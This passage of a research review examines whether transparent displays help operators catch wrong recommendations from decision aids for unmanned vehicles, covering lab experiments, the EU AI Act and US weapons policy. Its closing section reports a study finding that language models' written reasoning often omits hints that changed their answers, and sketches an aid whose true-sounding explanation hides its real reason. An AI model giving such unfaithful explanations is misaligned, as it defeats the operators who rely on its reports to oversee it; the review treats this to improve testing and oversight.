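The aid alone was right 87% of the time, and someone who always followed it would have beaten the average participant by 12 percentage points. On the vehicle-selection task, high transparency mainly helps people accept good advice, but it did not have that effect here.

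The researchers offer several possible reasons:

- Participants may have had too much to remember to make use of an explanation as well.
- The explanation may have told them little they did not know. Once they had found the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the text.
- The text was below the area where the ships moved, so participants may have decided that reading it repeatedly was not worth the effort.

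The researchers conclude that participants did not ignore the text, because they paused longer between moves when it first appeared (2.3 seconds, up from 1.7). But most adults need more than 2.3 seconds to read a 15-word sentence. Participants could have picked out only the ship and the numbers, since the sentence's format never changed. The extra 0.6 seconds is weak evidence that they considered the reason carefully.

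The explanation was also hard to check, because a participant would have had to remember how Ship 2 moved on each of the last 15 turns. On the vehicle-selection task, by contrast, a participant can compare every symbol on the graph with the map. Transparency may help less when the operator can no longer see the evidence behind the advice, for example after a drone's camera has moved away.

The results may also differ because participants had different amounts of practice. Those in the hostile-ship task had the aid for only 16 trials, while the benefit of transparency in the 2025 vehicle-selection experiments was clearest after 50 or more missions. A longer version of the hostile-ship task could test this.

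### Navigators and nuclear operators

In a 2024 experiment reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

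More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. They took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally made the work harder and slower, but transparency cancelled its effect on one outcome, the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning.

Transparency therefore offset a difficulty here, but it did not offset time pressure in the vehicle-selection task. The two cases involved different difficulties and outcomes. A good display can help people understand a complex situation by organising it, but no display can give them more time to read. The researchers advise care in using such displays for urgent decisions.

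This is some of the evidence closest to how professionals would supervise unmanned ships. But the navigators were asked to interpret the system, and the experiment did not measure how often they would have accepted a bad plan. Understanding the system better should help them reject a bad plan, although participants in the vehicle-selection task often had the information they needed and still accepted bad advice.

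*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two made small, local pieces of automation visible, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, software carried out whole operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing.

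According to the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex when the local automation was transparent. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the system also displayed what had failed and why.

The third experiment did not repeat these benefits. Crews monitored the software during a cold start of the plant, and transparency did not improve their awareness or help them reach their goals. They also detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The review suggests that the crews could not watch the plant and the software at the same time, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

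A vehicle aid that plans missions is more like the procedure software than an interlock, so the third result is a warning for designers of unmanned systems. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and where its reasoning appeared, so putting the same information on the main plant displays might have worked. For a drone operator, this would mean showing the aid's reasons on the map instead of on a second screen.

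### Experts bring their own standards

Unlike students, experienced operators can judge an aid's advice against how they would do the job themselves. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud as they watched two software agents direct simulated traffic. The displays showed which other aircraft affected each decision, and the display for one agent, Falcon, also showed its full plans.

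The controllers used this information to spot poor judgement. The other agent, Hawk, treated one aircraft as a constraint because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, too slowly to matter. They could see why the agent was overcautious, and they trusted it less as they saw more behaviour they considered unprofessional.

More detail was not always easier to use. Falcon planned the routes of many aircraft together, and one controller called its display "a lot to interpret". The simpler agent showed no plan, but its behaviour was generally easier to follow.

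These findings are preliminary and come from what controllers said, with no count of correct or incorrect decisions. They still suggest that an expert might also use a transparent display to notice when an aid has calculated everything correctly but followed a poor rule. The student experiments cannot measure this benefit because, in the vehicle-selection task, everyone works from the same rules and the aid's errors are omissions and miscalculations.

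### Supervising many vehicles at once

Transparency is useful only if operators have time to look at the information it provides, and they have less time as the number of vehicles rises. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed-reality control station with six professional drone pilots. The pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings and could take manual control of one at a time. A headset showed them a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with each drone's position, planned path and warnings.

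The pilots kept good awareness of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they tended to wait for alerts and respond to those. The study had only six pilots, so the exact limit is uncertain, and it did not compare levels of transparency. Still, it suggests that an operator with a large fleet may read the reasons for a vehicle's actions only after an alert. Detailed reasons would then do little to help the operator notice an error that triggers no alert.

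Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested a simpler kind of transparency in remote monitoring of road vehicles. In their study, 24 people played a remote operator watching three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles on video. Participants had to notice when a stationary vehicle was stuck and call for another operator to take it over.

Each video feed had a coloured border, a timer and a text message giving the reason for a stop. After a vehicle had been still for ten seconds, its border normally turned amber, which meant the stop was expected to be temporary. In each session, the researchers left this signal out of the last event for one vehicle. They expected that, without it, people would miss more vehicles that needed help.

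Instead, participants intervened more often without the signal, both when a vehicle needed help and when it did not. The amber border had apparently reassured them. It prevented unnecessary interventions, but also some necessary ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in response bias, similar to the greater readiness to accept advice that high transparency often produces in the vehicle-selection task.

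Participants had learned to expect the amber border, so they may have taken its absence for a fault. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an expected signal is missing, which may differ from what happens when people have never had one. The signal was also missing only at the end of a session, when participants might have behaved differently anyway.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is working as expected and give no such message when it is uncertain. The reassurance would then be justified, but only if the vehicle can detect its own problems. If it wrongly classifies a stop as temporary, the message would discourage the operator from helping.

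### What the reviews cover

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers more fields than the vehicle-selection experiments. The reviewers started with 1,714 search results from January 2000 to January 2021 and kept 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. About half were military, and the others came from civil defence, aviation, driving, nuclear power and robotics.

The results depended on what people had to do.

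| Participants' role | Experiments | What the automation did | Effect of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Four involved unmanned vehicles, one air traffic control and one airline diversions | Usually better decisions with no extra workload, but mixed effects on response time |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Two involved several drones, two ground robots and one nuclear plants | Moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance |
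| Only monitoring | 6 | Three involved a ground robot, two self-driving cars and one an automated wingman | Unclear |

The review's support for transparency is most relevant to decision aids for unmanned vehicles, because four of the six experiments on proposals involved them. But the review counts how many results went in each direction rather than estimating an average effect, because many papers reported too few statistics to combine. It found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate, although other researchers say it did in Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment.

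None of the review's experiments on unmanned vehicles reported using people who operated them professionally. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people without relevant expertise, and one did not describe its participants. The four with experts used nuclear operators, airline pilots and, in two cases, ordinary car drivers.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens and a review by van de Merwe and colleagues as evidence that showing an aid's reasons typically improves performance, especially when people are responding to the aid's suggestions. Responding to suggestions describes the vehicle-selection task well, but it describes less well work in which operators mainly watch vehicles carry out a plan and step in when something goes wrong.

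The syntheses also disagree, since Rajabiyazdi's did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. An average across different fields depends heavily on which studies it includes, and the nuclear experiments show how much the effect can vary even within one control room. Such an average cannot replace a trial at a particular drone control station with its own operators and realistic errors.

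## What do the results imply for human oversight of autonomous vehicles?

Requiring a person to approve a decision aid's recommendations stops some of its errors, but in the experiments many others got through, even when the display showed the aid's full workings. Rules on human oversight mostly require systems that people can understand and override. Neither Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nor the interface requirements in the US directive on autonomous weapons specifies how many errors the person has to catch. A transparent display can therefore help a system comply even if its operator doesn't reliably catch errors.

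### How many errors get past the operator?

An operator who accepts or rejects each recommendation acts as a filter on the aid's errors. The number of wrong recommendations that go ahead is

number of recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − correct rejection rate)

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants with the more reliable aid and the high-transparency display had a correct rejection rate of .65, so they accepted 35% of wrong recommendations. The table applies that rate and two comparison rates to 1,000 recommendations from aids of different quality.

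| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors accepted at a correct rejection rate of .50 | At .65 | At .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| 10% | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 5% | 25 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Halving the aid's errors reduces the number that get through by as much as halving the share that the operator misses. If the share of wrong advice fell from 10% to 5% and the correct rejection rate fell from .65 to .30, the same number of errors would get through.

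Small risks add up over a watch. If 35 in 1,000 recommendations are both wrong and accepted, an operator who handles 20 recommendations has about a 50% chance of accepting at least one wrong one, assuming the missions are independent.

Adding a second operator would help less than it seems, because people who look at the same display are likely to miss the same errors. If two people each missed 35% of errors independently, about 12 in 100 would get past both, so the true figure would probably be higher. The AI Act relies on this kind of double check for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

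### When does a human check improve on the aid?

People who check an aid's recommendations reject some good ones along with the bad, so their oversight has to be judged on both. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, the aid alone was right on 82.5% of missions, people without recommendations on 85%, and people with recommendations and additional information on 91%. People given both therefore made about half as many errors as the aid alone (9 per 100 missions, compared with 17.5).

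These are laboratory figures from students who learned after every mission whether they had been right.

The 91% is also a poor measure of how well people caught the aid's errors. If they never refused good advice, all their errors would be bad recommendations they accepted, and their correct rejection rate would be only 49%. If they refused 5% of the good advice, it would be about 72%. In the same experiment, additional information raised participants' sensitivity but also made them more inclined to agree with the aid.

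Whether a human check reduces the total number of errors depends on how good the aid already is. The operator has to reject more bad recommendations than good ones. If H is the hit rate and CR the correct rejection rate, this happens only while the aid's reliability is below

CR / (CR + 1 − H)

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants had a hit rate of 86% and a correct rejection rate of 72% with low transparency. At those rates, people improve on the aid only if its accuracy is below about 84%. With high transparency, the rates were 91% and 73%, which raises that limit to 89%.

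With an aid that is right 95% of the time, people with the second pair of rates would catch about 37 of the 50 bad recommendations in every 1,000, but reject about 86 of the 950 good ones. They would choose the right vehicle more often if they accepted every recommendation. In practice, they would probably accept advice more readily as they learned how accurate the aid was, so the loss in accuracy would be smaller.

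The calculation changes if accepting a bad recommendation does more harm than refusing a good one. If it does ten times as much harm, the same check is worthwhile until the aid is right almost 99% of the time. For a very reliable aid, then, the reason to require human approval is to catch the few errors that would do serious or irreversible harm. Requiring approval for routine choices could make the results worse.

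### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), this means the operator must know what the system can and cannot do, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop or change its operation.

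The article refers to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, particularly in systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, such as vehicle-selection aids.

Even so, Article 14 probably applies directly to few such aids. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also largely leaves civil drones and their remote-control equipment to EU aviation law, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law. The Act treats marine equipment and road vehicles similarly. Article 14 is more likely to apply directly to stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement.

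It does not apply to anyone yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date for AI embedded in products as 2 August 2028.

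The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. If a provider follows them, its system will be presumed to comply. The standards could therefore determine whether a provider has to show that operators actually catch errors, or only that the display enables them to.

### What US military policy asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

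The directive requires an operator interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives "transparent feedback on system status", and that has clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the drones and the patrol boat in the search for the missing man.

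Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks.

These requirements may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September 2026. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior-level review as part of the process.

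### How many aircraft may one person supervise?

The US rules for small civil drones, known as Part 107, took effect in 2016 and prohibit anyone from acting as the remote pilot of more than one aircraft at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive this limit and has done so for drone light shows. In August 2025 it proposed separate rules that would allow one person to oversee several highly automated aircraft flying beyond the operator's sight.

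A limit on how many aircraft one person may supervise is easy to enforce, but the number of aircraft only roughly indicates the operator's workload. An operator may be able to supervise ten drones that follow fixed routes and rarely need a decision, yet be overloaded by three that keep proposing new targets to inspect.

### Does a transparent display satisfy the rules?

Transparency supplies part of what human oversight requires. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed twelve articles that mention oversight and concluded that it goes a step beyond transparency. An overseer needs to know enough to understand what the system is doing, and also needs the power to intervene. The White House memorandum similarly defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

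Participants who used the high-transparency display in the vehicle-selection task had the knowledge and authority to catch errors, yet they still accepted about a quarter to a third of the wrong recommendations. To catch an error, an operator also has to look for it, find it and recognise that it matters.

Making operators aware of automation bias may not be enough either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, even a more specific message, to slow down and check the display, did not make participants more accurate. A provider could tell operators about the bias in a training session and cite that as evidence that it had addressed the problem, even if the operators were no more accurate afterwards.

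The displays in the experiments provide more than the US requirement for feedback on system status. A screen could meet that requirement by showing where a vehicle is, which mode it is in and whether its equipment works, without explaining its choices. The directive separately calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers who are not present when the operator has to decide.

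Saghafian and colleagues also cite four questions that a transparent system should help its users answer: why it did one thing rather than another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. The high-transparency display in the vehicle-selection task mainly answers the first. A participant who notices that the aid left out the rain can reject the whole plan, but cannot add the rain and have the aid recalculate.

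### What should designers and testers do?

The experiments support some practical advice, but most of it extrapolates from the laboratory to a working control station. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only inferred.

| Advice | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often operators reject wrong advice, as well as speed and trust | High transparency can improve speed or trust while correct rejections stay level | Planted errors would reveal the same gap among working operators |
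| Make checking cheap when stakes are high | In one experiment, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when mistakes cost more. In another, a short reason helped them reject wrong suggestions | Easier checks would help professionals avoid costly errors |
| Reserve time for checking | Students were less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25 | How much time operators need at a particular station |
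| Don't judge a change in checking without error data | A fuller display reduced paid checks without improving accuracy | Whether the same reduction would be safe elsewhere |

Airport security already tests its staff with planted errors, using software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. An organisation that controls unmanned vehicles could plant wrong recommendations in a simulator, or in live work if the software cancelled any resulting order before a vehicle moved. It would need nearly 90 planted errors to estimate a correct rejection rate of around .65 to within 10 percentage points. Twenty operators could each be given four or five of them, but that would be too few to judge any one operator.

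Some of the errors planted in a test should leave the advice correct, as in the vehicle-selection task. Otherwise operators would score well by rejecting advice whenever they see a mistake, a habit that leads them to reject good advice in real work.

Planting errors can also bias a test of oversight. If an aid is wrong on 1% of recommendations, one planted error per 100 doubles the errors operators could encounter. They may then check more closely than usual, which would make oversight look better than it is. This is an inference from the finding that people seem to examine a less reliable aid more closely. Varying the rate of planted errors could show the size of this effect.

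Designers should make it easier to compare advice with the evidence, especially where an error could lose a vehicle or hurt someone. The display might place the aid's travel time next to the weather report it used, or open the relevant part of the map with one click. It could also let the operator correct a figure and see whether the recommendation changes. An operator who added the missing 14 for rain would see the aid switch from UAV 1 to UGV 2 without having to redo the comparison. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* recommends research on tasks where operators can adjust a plan in this way, so the benefit is still an inference.

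A designer can estimate how many vehicles an operator can supervise and still have time to check the recommendations. Suppose each vehicle produces one recommendation every two minutes, each decision takes 15 seconds, including checking, and the operator needs 30% of the time for other work. That leaves 84 seconds for decisions in every two minutes, enough for five vehicles.

Interruptions could sharply reduce the number of vehicles one operator can supervise. Saghafian and colleagues cite evidence that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. If the operator needed an extra 27 seconds for each recommendation, each one would take 42 seconds to handle, and the same person could supervise only two vehicles. The driving figure may not apply to a control station, but the example shows why trials should include the operator's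 other duties.

If people don't have enough time to check, the organisation can assign fewer vehicles to each person or let the vehicles wait safely for a decision. It can also remove the approval step for choices where a mistake would do little harm. Asking people to check faster would recreate the time pressure that made students less accurate.

If operators open the weather report half as often with a new display, testers should look at how many planted errors the operators reject before deciding whether the change is an improvement.

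Testers would also have to repeat the work after updates. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to a learned system's training data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, and that reviewing one version can take longer than developing the next. An operator who has learned where the old version fails may look for the new version's errors in the wrong places. Wood and Hamilton propose that legal and operational advisers work inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. Trials with planted errors could become part of that process, although they do not propose this.

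### Would the findings apply to learned AI?

The displays in the vehicle-selection task accurately show a simple calculation, so an operator can find errors by comparing them with the map. Many newer systems learn from large amounts of data and have no simple calculation to show. They can still produce explanations, but these may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what led to the recommendation.

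In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. These models date from early 2025 and were answering exam questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about vehicle aids. But the experiment shows that a detailed account of a decision can leave out something that determined it.

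An explanation that is true but isn't the aid's actual reason could mislead even a careful operator. Suppose an aid has learned from past missions that mostly suited drones, and therefore recommends UAV 1 in the invented mission with rain. Its written explanation is that UAV 1 is harder to discover. The operator checks the map, finds that this is true (30 against 36) and accepts the recommendation. UGV 2 is still the better choice because it is better on time and fuel, which together have 55% of the weight.

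An operator can judge advice without knowing how the aid arrived at it. If the aid claims that UAV 1 will arrive in 20 minutes, the operator can check that claim against the distance and the weather, whether or not the arrival time influenced the recommendation. Unfaithful explanations can therefore still help people catch false statements. They are much less useful for finding what the aid overlooked, and participants could catch many errors in the vehicle-selection task by noticing what it had overlooked.

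Designers can avoid part of the problem by using machine learning only where they need it. A learned model might estimate how much fog will slow each vehicle, while an ordinary calculation combines the estimates with the mission's weights. The display could then show the final comparison accurately, though it still could not fully explain the fog estimates.

Engineers can also test explanations before operators use them. If the explanation for a recommended vehicle is rain on the other route, they can remove the rain from the aid's input and run the aid again. If the recommendation stays the same, the rain was probably not decisive. Repeating this test over many missions would show which kinds of explanation are reliable enough to display.

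A trial with planted errors works even if the aid's explanations do not reflect how it reached its recommendations, because the trial counts the wrong recommendations that operators accept. For a learned aid, some of the planted errors should come with reasons that are true but do not justify the recommendation, since operators cannot catch these errors by checking the stated facts.
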